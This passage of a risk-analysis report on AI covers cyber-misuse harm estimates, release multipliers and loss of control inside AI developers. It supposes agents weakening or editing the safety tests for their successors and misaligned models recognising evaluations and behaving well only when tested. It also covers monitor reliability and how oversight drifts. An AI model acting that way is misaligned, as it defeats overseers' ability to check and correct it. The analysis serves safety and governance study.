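Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor assuming that attackers get no useful help from AI. They used police and industry data, mostly from the previous two or three years, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To estimate the chance of success, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, to divide an attack into the stages an attacker must complete. They then multiplied the chances of completing each stage.

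They then needed a proxy for how useful an AI system is to attackers. They considered about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because the tests were multiple-choice or were marked by another AI model. They kept Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty.

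The central step was to ask experts how many more people would attempt this kind of attack, and how much more often they would succeed, if an AI could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. Their answers are informed guesses, because nobody has data connecting benchmark results to crime. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the truth lay within that range.

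Murray and colleagues turned these answers into probability distributions and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. This produces a range of possible totals, which reflects the large uncertainty in the inputs better than a single figure would.

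In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. In some models the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others from AI making attacks more successful or more damaging.

The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, where expected harm fell. Part of the fall probably comes from the way the estimates were made. For a quantity such as damage per attack, the average in these models is:

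(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

If the most likely damage is $10 million and the range runs from $4 million to $100 million, the average is $24 million. If an estimator keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to $4 million to $16 million, the average drops to $10 million, even though the estimator hasn't said that AI makes attacks less damaging. Murray and colleagues noticed that their estimators often narrowed the range this way. The estimators also argued that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, so the drop in estimated damage may be partly real.

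### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues asked human experts to estimate values for only one of their nine attack models, ransomware against small businesses, because a single model required 50 estimates from each expert. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave one round of estimates, discussed them in a workshop, and then gave a second. For the other eight attack models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five imaginary experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values.

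The ransomware model allowed a comparison between simulated and human experts. On the chances of completing each stage, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The total is calculated by multiplying the factors, so two factors that were each 70% lower would by themselves make it about 11 times smaller (0.3² = 0.09).

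Probability estimates cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much they can vary. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of people who might take up cybercrime, have no such limit, and the human experts also disagreed most about quantities.

Both the human and the simulated experts gave questionable estimates, so the human answers can't be treated as the correct ones. One human expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimates for a weak AI and a very strong one. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, although their instructions said that it could also solve all the easier ones.

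The finding of uplift in seven of nine models therefore mostly reflects one language model's estimates. Some uplift is believable, since few people doubt that AI helps with phishing, but its estimated size deserves little weight, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results also describe an earlier generation of AI. The highest Cybench score Murray and colleagues used was 55%, and by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had excluded that benchmark from their work because models were scoring about 93%.

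The exercise was still useful because it showed that people who study AI-assisted crime seem to agree fairly well on how much a model improves the chance of completing a stage, but much less on how many more people will attempt these crimes. Police forces, insurers and researchers who monitor criminal forums are more likely to have evidence on the number of attempts, which better benchmarks will not settle.

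### A dollar estimate for public access

Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI. They suggested that a later version could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues built a similar adjustment into their calculation. They calculate expected harm for each kind of attack as *N* × *P* × *h* (attempts a year, chance of success and harm per success), add up the results, and scale them by a multiplier, *s*, for the release condition:

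harm under a release condition = *s* × harm under public access

They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. One row covers ransomware and network takeovers at large organisations, with 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success:

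50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

The multiplication is right in all ten rows. But correct arithmetic is no evidence that the inputs are accurate, because Anterola and colleagues chose them so that the rows would add up to $500 billion. If there were really 25,000 attempts, some other figure would have to rise to keep the total the same.

They then estimate what public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add. For the same row, they assume that AI leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed:

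5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% is used because Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an undefended network in six of ten attempts. The paper also multiplies estimated chances for each stage of such an attack and gets 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it. With the lower figure, this row would add $1.7 billion.

The added harm across all ten rows comes to $67.9 billion a year. Most of this, $49.65 billion, comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes that have little to do with the abilities that made Mythos Preview remarkable. The same method gives $49.9 billion for a model that never finishes the simulated attack and $55.9 billion for one at the level of GPT-5.5.

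The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline, even with the same inputs. Public access to Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion in harm compared with a world without AI, $12 billion compared with one in which everyone can already use GPT-5.5, and nothing compared with one in which an equally capable model is already public. The first figure overstates the cost of releasing this one model because it includes harm that older models could also cause.

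The first comparison is also somewhat doubtful. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion as the cost of cybercrime without AI, but the estimate is from early 2026, when criminals had been using AI for years. The baseline may already include some of the harm the paper attributes to AI.

### The release multipliers

The multipliers adjust this estimate for each release condition so that the conditions can be compared. The multiplier is 1 for public access, 2 for open weights and almost 0 for internal use. For the other two conditions, it differs across five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals (tier 1) to states (tier 5). The table shows the added harm after applying the multipliers for vetted users.

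| Attacker tier | Added harm, public access | Multiplier, public access with safety filters | Multiplier, vetted users | Added harm, vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26.4 billion | 0.60 | 0.001 | $0.03 billion |
| 2 | $23.25 billion | 0.58 | 0.005 | $0.12 billion |
| 3 | $18 billion | 0.55 | 0.009 | $0.16 billion |
| 4 | $0.24 billion | 0.50 | 0.045 | $0.01 billion |
| 5 | $0.01 billion | 0.45 | 0.090 | under $0.01 billion |
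| Total | $67.9 billion | – | – | $0.32 billion |

By the same method, open weights would add $135.8 billion a year and public access with filters $39.3 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's SB 53. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access (1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 0.015). Given the range for the cost of cybercrime, the target could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 7%. The comparison is loose because the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes, so a total above $1 billion would not mean that anyone had broken the law.

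On these figures, only vetted access and internal use stay under the limit. But the multipliers are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, and the result for vetted access depends on them. They assume that vetting and monitoring remove more than 99% of the harm from attackers in tier 3. If 4.7% of that harm remained instead of 0.9%, the total would reach $1 billion. No developer has published the data needed to tell which percentage is closer to the truth, such as how often its vetting approves a criminal.

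Some of the guesses also look odd. Anterola and colleagues assume that filters stop more of the harm from states than from low-skilled criminals, although states should be better at getting round them. They do not argue that advanced attackers' requests are easier to recognise, which might explain the difference. They also set the multiplier for open weights at 2 for every tier. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and expertise, so the added risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, at least until one of them publishes a version without safeguards that others can run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear how much more risk open weights pose than closed ones, so a single multiplier of 2 overstates how well this is understood.

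The question is no longer entirely hypothetical, because Anthropic now sells models of this class to the public behind filters. But nobody could detect a rise of something like $39 billion a year in the cost of cybercrime, because the uncertainty about the current cost is more than 20 times as large.

### Existing criminals and better defences

Anterola and colleagues describe their total as an upper bound because they set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero. But they also leave out the potentially large harm from AI helping existing criminals succeed more often. Their general formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but their calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI causes and assumes that existing criminals succeed as often as before.

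If existing attackers in the first three tiers reached the same success rates as the newcomers, the row for large organisations would become:

55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million − $100 billion = $32 billion

That is $32 billion rather than $12 billion. Making the same change in all six rows for those tiers, including this one, would add $96.5 billion to the overall estimate and bring it to about $164 billion. The total for vetted users would rise from $0.32 billion to about $0.82 billion, and it would exceed $1 billion if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year rather than $500 billion.

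The missing benefits could be just as large. Anterola and colleagues test what happens if defensive AI cancels part of the added harm from common crimes. Cancelling half lowers the total from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion, and cancelling all of it leaves about $18 billion. Defensive AI can also reduce losses unrelated to AI, since a better email filter stops ordinary scams too. If it prevented 12% of all cybercrime losses, both existing and added, it would offset the entire $67.9 billion (0.12 × $567.9 billion ≈ $68 billion).

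Whether defenders will do that well is uncertain. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected AI to help attackers more in the short term, but thought a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. They found that AI had already increased attacks on people, such as voice scams, on a large scale, while defenders had made little use of it to repair software flaws. They also recommended giving defenders early access, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did in 2026.

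Early access shows why a single multiplier for each release condition is too simple. Restricting a model limits both attackers and the defenders who aren't on the access list. A fuller estimate would use one multiplier for harm and another for protection, and the best release condition would be the one with the lowest net harm. That condition might well change over time, from vetted access at first to wider access once the main flaws had been repaired.

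### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that they could not produce a defensible figure. Analysts can check cybercrime estimates against records and correct them because cybercrime is so common, but there have been almost no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks. Nobody has observed how often attackers would complete every stage, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

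Some stages of an attack mainly require information, and others require materials, equipment or practical skill. Current models already do very well on tests of the information stages. Anterola and colleagues argue that this may not raise the overall risk much as long as the practical stages remain difficult, but they think automated laboratories and specialised design software are making those stages easier.

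This argument understates how much better information adds to the risk. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance, however difficult the other stages are. If a novice's chance of getting the information right rose from 40% to 80% and the chance of completing the other stages stayed at 1%, the overall chance would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. That is still small, but the doubling matters when the harm could be catastrophic. Better information stops adding to the risk only once success at that stage is nearly certain.

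The available measurements are too few to show whether newer models give more help. In Anthropic's trials, people who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written plans as those without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just under the company's preset warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The groups were small and no confidence intervals were published, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

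To produce a figure, researchers would need a test that the best models cannot yet get top scores on, that several companies have validated, and that covers the whole path from plan to harm. No existing test meets all three conditions. They would also need experts to estimate how much AI helps at each practical stage, with no record of attacks to check those estimates against. Anterola and colleagues are right not to give a figure, because an invented one would probably look as precise as the cyber estimate with even less evidence to support it.

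### What a term for governance would require

None of these formulas has a separate term for governance. Anterola and colleagues do break each release multiplier into parts:

*s* = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

The multiplier has five parts: the share of attackers who can get in, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, the chance that nobody detects the misuse, and the exposure that remains through routes such as theft. For vetted access, Anterola and colleagues assume that almost every state could get an account by posing as a legitimate customer. But the multiplier for states is 0.09, so the other controls must be stopping about 91% of the harm.

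Governance affects each of these parts, because somebody has to pay for the vetting team and read the alerts. But the multiplier describes a release condition that stays the same all year and works as intended. Fable 5's access and safeguards changed several times in its first summer. The multiplier also leaves out how often the controls lapse, how long a lapse lasts, and whether the people in charge act when they learn of it.

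Time would be a better unit for this than an abstract governance score. Let *f* be the share of the year during which the controls have failed and a model meant for vetted users is as exposed as a public one. Then:

expected harm = (1 − *f*) × $0.32 billion + *f* × $67.9 billion

*f* = failures per year × days until someone corrects each one ÷ 365

With these figures, the total reaches $1 billion when *f* is about 1%, or less than four days a year. The exact number depends on the guesses behind the multipliers, but it suggests that how quickly a company notices and corrects a failure could matter more than a modest improvement in its vetting.

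Stolen weights need separate treatment because nobody can undo the theft. If a thief published the weights halfway through the year, the model would count as open for the remaining six months and every year after. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, even a 1% annual chance of such a theft would add about $0.7 billion to the first year's expected harm.

An analyst who added such a term would have to avoid double counting. Detection failure is already part of the multiplier, so the new term should cover only periods when detection or another control works worse than usual. The analyst would also need to know which failures tend to happen together, since a common cause such as a rushed launch can weaken vetting and monitoring at the same time. Governance also affects more than exposure. The prospect of prosecution may reduce the number of attempts, and a rule that makes hospitals install updates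 reduces both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm it does. Tse and colleagues treat protections like the hospital rule as a separate dimension, societal resilience, so the same model can be above the risk threshold in one society and below it in another.

Most of the data would have to come from developers' records of how often each control failed, when the failure began, when someone noticed, who had the power to act, and how long they took. New York's incident reports, which start in January 2027, could supply some of it, but only if they record when a failure began as well as when the company found it.

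## Loss of control inside a developer

In Anterola and colleagues' estimate of misuse, the multiplier for internal use is almost zero, because outside criminals can hardly reach a model that its developer keeps to itself. The estimate leaves out what the model might do to the developer. An agent inside an AI company may write code, change the infrastructure that runs the company's models, and work on the tests used to decide whether the next model is safe to release. If it does this badly, or against the company's wishes, it can cause serious harm without any outsider being involved.

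### A threat model without outside users

Vetting users and suspending accounts do little about an agent that works for the company's own engineers. The most important part of access is then what the model itself can reach.

Timing is also a problem. A release date gives the company an obvious point at which to test the model and make a decision. Internal use starts earlier and can grow in small steps, such as when an engineer gives an agent one more permission to finish a job. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced the model.

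Errors made inside a company can also reach the public later. Suppose an agent accidentally weakens a safety test. The company runs the test on its next model, gets a good result and releases the model. Customers then have a model that nobody has properly checked, even if the agent that weakened the test was never released.

### What counts as loss of control

According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), a developer has lost control when its people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to its code, infrastructure, tests or deployment in time to prevent serious harm to the company or society. Under this definition, a company that needs a month to undo a change has lost control if the harm will arrive within a week. Ordinary bugs and security failures count only if they plausibly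 contribute to such a state.

Other definitions would classify the same incident differently. Suppose an agent makes unwanted changes to a company's test software for a week before engineers notice and restore it. By Carlucci and colleagues' definition, the company lost control if serious harm could have followed within that week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count the incident, because it requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also requires that there be no clear way to regain control, but it includes cases where people passively give up control as well as cases where AI undermines it.

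*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a lower bar, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The week of unwanted changes might well qualify, even if no serious harm was possible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Engineers who could have stopped the agent at any moment, but did not know they needed to, might still have had control in this sense.

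*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". When a company says it has never experienced loss of control, readers therefore need to know which definition it used. The stricter definitions suit a discussion of global catastrophe, but a developer that wants to act before a problem becomes irreversible needs a definition closer to Carlucci and colleagues'. The developer would still have to decide what "reliably" and "serious" mean.

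According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a catastrophic loss of control requires a capable model, a tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. In February the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required. Models have improved considerably since then. Internal deployment can provide the opportunity, and a developer has more control over how it deploys a model internally than over the model's capabilities and tendencies.

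### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Carlucci and colleagues took their methods from safety engineering, including the work of Nancy Leveson, who criticised the Swiss cheese model. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) argued that engineers usually explain an accident as a chain of events in which one failure leads to another. They try to prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between the events. This works for many mechanical failures, but accidents can also happen when every part does what its designers intended.

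One example in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. The leg sensors produced false signals when the legs unfolded, as engineers would have expected, but the software requirements did not mention this. Although the sensors and software both worked as designed, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

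Extra safeguards can cause new problems. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software, in case one contained an error. All the software problems found in flight testing came from the system that managed the two versions.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A safe system stays within certain constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A controller (a person, program or organisation) acts to keep the system within them and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using its process model, which is its picture of the system's current state. If feedback is missing or late, this picture becomes wrong, and a sensible decision can be dangerous. For managers, control also requires responsibility for the constraint, authority to act and accountability for the outcome.

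*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) applies the model to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Scientists had shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactors. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the test. During a restart, the two substances reacted and produced gas. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust, and pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. The protective equipment worked as designed, but nobody had checked whether the assumptions behind the design still held.

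In this approach, risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, which is quite different from expected harm.

### Hazard analysis in four steps

Leveson and Thomas' handbook explains how to apply the accident model before anything has gone wrong. The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Losses. Analysts decide which outcomes are unacceptable and identify the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to those losses in the worst circumstances. They turn each hazard into a constraint by stating what must be true instead.
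2. Control structure. They map who controls what, by which actions and with what feedback.
3. Unsafe control actions. For each action, they ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Loss scenarios. They work out why an unsafe action might happen, or why a correct one might have no effect.

Analysts also have to draw a boundary around the system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of builders repairing a roof. A worker's death is a loss, and the unguarded edge is a fall hazard. The builders can fence the roof they are repairing but not the neighbour's, so only the first is inside the boundary.

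### A limit set for last year's model

Suppose a company lets an AI agent change its software, including the software that tests new models. Under a rule from last year, the agent may work for four hours before an engineer spends an hour checking the results. Last year's model made about ten changes in four hours, so the engineer had six minutes to check each one. In March the company switches to a model that makes 200, which leaves 18 seconds for each. The four-hour limit stays because the people who set it have moved to other work and nobody has taken over responsibility for the rule.

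A company can lose control of its own software if its safeguards do not match the abilities of the model in use. This mismatch is one of eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues identify. The company must therefore keep its safeguards matched to the model at all times. If they fall behind, it must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

An analyst draws the control structure with the software at the bottom, then the agent that changes it, then the engineer, who checks the agent's work and can stop the agent. Whoever sets the four-hour limit belongs above the engineer, but the analyst has no name to write there. Engineers report whether they have finished their checks, but the structure lacks feedback on how many changes each check covered.

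The table applies the third step to one action, shortening the limit.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The limit is still four hours after the new model arrives |
| Someone takes it and creates a hazard | The limit drops to ten minutes, and engineers approve work unread to keep up |
| Someone takes it too late | The limit drops in May, two months after the new model started |
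| It ends too soon | The company restores the four-hour limit before testing whether engineers can cope |

The last step is to explain how these things could happen. The engineers may think that the safety team is responsible for the limit, while the safety team expects the engineers to speak up if it is wrong. A manager may see that engineers complete every check on time and conclude that the process is working. Or an engineer may ask for a shorter limit and wait six weeks for a committee to meet. The company could address these problems, respectively, by naming an owner for the limit, reporting the number of changes per check, and letting engineers shorten the limit immediately and justify the change afterwards.

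No part of this system has failed. The agent keeps to its limit, the engineers carry out every check, and the new model may behave better than the old one. A capability test could have shown that the new model worked faster, but not that a rule elsewhere in the company depended on the model being slower. Leveson suggests that a standing check for changes in the catalyst could have warned of the danger at Moerdijk. The AI company could similarly require someone to review every limit before a new model starts work.

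### Three analyses of a generic developer

Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary developer they put together from published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports, laws and research. They assumed it already had reasonable safeguards, including security for its weights, monitoring, human review of code and incident reporting. They then used three methods to look for remaining problems.

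| Method | What it examines | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Whether the published plan for control is complete and consistent | About 50 gaps and inconsistencies |
| STPA | How the controls could fail to keep the system safe | Correct actions can come too late to help |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Whether controls that work as designed can weaken in ordinary use | Four ways in which this could happen |

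For STECA, they recorded who carries out each control action, what it acts on and what feedback comes back. Public sources described everyday safeguards in some detail but were much less clear about who decides on those safeguards. Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the policy on the model's access to sensitive internal resources up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries that California requires;
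- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work to a more trusted one, if confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The sources also described several mechanisms that enforce a policy without identifying who writes or updates it, the same gap that caused the problem with the four-hour limit.

Carlucci and colleagues found that a senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but that no named counterpart can reduce that use. Permissions will tend to grow if one person can approve widening them and nobody is responsible for narrowing them. The contrast is less clear in the study's own list of controls, under which the safety officer can also "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making decisions about scaling. It is more convincing to say only that the public record does not identify who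 would withdraw a model that staff are already using.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that these gaps in the public record do not prove that the controls are absent in practice. A company may have an owner for every policy without publishing the owners' names. The missing names are more troubling for the catastrophic-risk assessments and quarterly summaries, because the law requires these and outsiders should be able to verify them. The imaginary developer may also look more complete than any real one, because it can have a role that only one company has disclosed.

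The STPA analysis had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. A language model helped generate about 250 loss scenarios, and a separate instance sorted them into 35 types. In one case, the safety team stops an agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have received the warning late, or understood the danger but had to wait for approval.

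The researchers used FRAM to look for problems that could develop even if everyone did their job reasonably well. The most important is probably gradual drift. The same policies affect how engineers use the agent, what it may do, how reviewers check its work and when an alert goes to a person. If the company wants more output, it may grant exceptions and relax several of these controls over the same few months, so that they weaken slowly from a common cause. Leveson describes a similar process before the 1984 disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, where managers cut staff, postponed maintenance and eliminated refrigeration. No single decision made the plant dangerous, but eventually a small error was enough to cause a catastrophe.

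A change of model can suddenly create the same mismatch. The other two patterns make checks less independent. As an agent writes more of a company's code, tests and documentation, reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its old work. Reviewers may also check whether the agent's code matches its explanation, instead of judging for themselves whether the code is sound.

All of these patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues have not shown that any of them happens at a real developer. FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but this team had only documents. They did discard two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was an ordinary software-quality problem.

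### How far to trust the method

Two competent analysts can reach different results. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that the control structure depends on the analyst's perspective and strongly affects the rest of the analysis. In the four-hour example, an analyst who drew only the engineer, the agent and the software would miss that the limit had no owner. Carlucci and colleagues accept this and present their results as one defensible application. The method makes the analysts' choices visible, so others can challenge them.

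The evidence that STPA finds more problems than older methods is encouraging but limited. Leveson describes a comparison at a single fertiliser plant. An expert team using HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation, produced 436 actions but missed a design flaw that contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, which knew nothing about the fire, found the causes in less than half the time. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students found STPA more effective than two older techniques but slower. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA takes much less time than traditional methods, which may be true only for experienced teams.

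It is also uncertain how well these methods handle a model that deliberately works against its controls. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover this case. Leveson says STPA can include intentional causes, but Barrett and colleagues do not try to address alignment with their STPA-based framework, and they leave open whether it would work for AI at or above human level.

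Analysts do not have to predict everything a model might try. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that engineers usually cannot foresee every accident in a complex system but can still prevent whole classes of them. If a company never gives an agent access to the tests for the agent's successor, the agent cannot change them directly, whether by mistake or on purpose. Someone still has to enforce the rule, and the agent may still be able to change the tests indirectly.

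### Why the results have no probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues concluded that every step of quantitative risk modelling fails for loss of control. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's researchers could divide a cyberattack into recognised stages and use crime data to estimate some of the numbers in their risk model. There is no established way to divide loss of control into stages. No catastrophic case has occurred, so analysts have no past rate to start from. Tests of an AI model's tendencies are too immature to provide reliable inputs.

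A record without catastrophes is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five companies have each used powerful agents for three years without a catastrophe. If each company had an 18% chance of a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 15 company-years (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). The record therefore cannot rule out a very high risk, and it is even weaker evidence about next year's models.

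Leveson and Thomas object more broadly that, while engineers can calculate failure probabilities for parts that fail at random, software and people do not behave that way. Calculations for physical parts can be badly wrong too. The manufacturer of one aircraft's lithium-ion batteries estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

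*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on their motives, capabilities and ability to avoid oversight. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in simulations, probably in part because the researchers built the simulated scenarios around the qualities they scored. The score may still help a company compare models. However, it does not give the probability that a developer will lose control, and it would not change if the developer appointed someone to keep its safeguards up to date.

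The lack of probabilities makes it hard for a company with 35 types of loss scenario, and time to deal with only five, to know where to start. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but this puts an unlikely scenario above a much likelier one whose loss is less severe. Carlucci and colleagues leave the ranking to people inside a developer, who can see its incident records and know how much work its reviewers can handle.

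### When a finished analysis replaces safety

A company may come to treat the completed analysis as evidence that it is safe. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report concluded that the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features. At Moerdijk, government inspectors made a few spot checks but mainly confirmed that the company had the right written procedures.

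A developer could fill an empty box in a control diagram with someone's name without giving that person enough time or authority to do the job. Even an accurate diagram can go out of date as soon as the developer changes its model.

For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring developers to report regular figures on how their controls are working, as well as publish frameworks. These figures could include the amount of AI-written code compared with the reviewers' capacity, the time between a warning and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. Some of the details could help an attacker, so developers would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. In the four-hour example, an auditor who received monthly figures would have seen the number of changes per check rise from 10 to 200 in March.

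## Reaching one judgement from different kinds of evidence

An auditor who receives monthly figures on a company's code reviews still has to combine them with everything else known about its models. Evidence about capability is mostly test scores, such as 6 completed attacks in 10 attempts. Evidence about access includes rates, such as how often a filter blocks a jailbreak, and logs of what an account asked for. Evidence about governance is mostly documents and testimony, such as a policy naming the person who can halt training and a manager's assurance that this person would do it.

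These kinds of evidence have no common unit, go out of date at different speeds, and differ in how far outsiders can check them. Another laboratory can repeat a capability test, but usually only the company's own staff know how its managers behaved in an emergency. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside AI companies, combined model tests with non-public information on internal use and monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main options for reaching a conclusion from such a mixture are a single score, a weakest-link rule, a probabilistic network and a safety case.

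### Scores and weakest links

The simplest method is to give each factor a safety mark and take a weighted average. A minister or a customer can then compare 30 models quickly, and an assessor who uses the same weights for all of them cannot quietly favour one. A weakest-link rule uses the lowest mark instead, so that a well-written policy cannot make up for a broken filter.

Both methods can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose tests show convincingly that model A cannot carry out or help with a certain attack, but its weights are open and its developer has hardly any oversight. Model B is good at the attack, but only vetted customers can use it and its developer is well run.

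| | Capability | Access | Governance | Average | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 8 | 8 | 5.7 | 1 |

Model B scores as safer on both measures, even though it might contribute to this attack and model A would not. Averaging also gives companies an incentive to improve whatever is easiest, which for most of them is the paperwork.

The weakest-link rule is right for steps that all have to work. If staff notice only 30% of dangerous incidents, the company can respond to at most 30% of them, however fast it is. The rule doesn't suit a set of barriers that an attacker has to get past, because the share of attacks that succeed cannot be higher than the share that gets past the best barrier. For model A, the best barrier is the model's own inability. The rule also gives the same result for marks of 3, 9 and 9 as for 3, 3 and 3, so a company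 with one problem looks no better than a company with three.

### Probabilistic networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain, such as whether a monitor works, and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the main advantages of these networks for AI are that they make the causal structure explicit, including stages of an attack that depend on earlier ones, and that analysts can update them with new benchmark results, red-team exercises or incidents.

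For example, suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its agents is making changes it shouldn't. A working monitor would raise an alert within a month in 90% of such cases and a faulty one in 10%, and neither gives false alarms. A month passes without an alert. If the company were certain that the monitor works, it could lower its estimate from 20% to about 2.4%. If it is only 70% sure, the estimate falls much less:

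chance of no alert if the agent is misbehaving = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

chance that the agent is misbehaving, given no alert = (0.2 × 0.34) ÷ (0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8) ≈ 7.8%

Doubt about the monitor has tripled the estimated danger from the agent. Averaging separate scores for the two would not show how the agent's danger depends on the monitor.

The result is only as reliable as the 70% estimate, though, and the best available source for that may be expert guesses. The number of guesses also grows quickly as conditions are added. If ten yes-or-no conditions affect one outcome, the analyst may need a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰).

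Overlooking a dependence between pieces of evidence can distort a judgement more than estimating a probability badly. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against its developer's intentions, and that a misaligned model would pass any one safety test half the time. After five passes, an analyst who treats the tests as independent would put the chance of misalignment at about 0.35%. But if a misaligned model either recognises all five as tests and behaves well, or recognises none and fails, the chance is about 5%, because the other four passes add no information to the first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

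### Building a safety case

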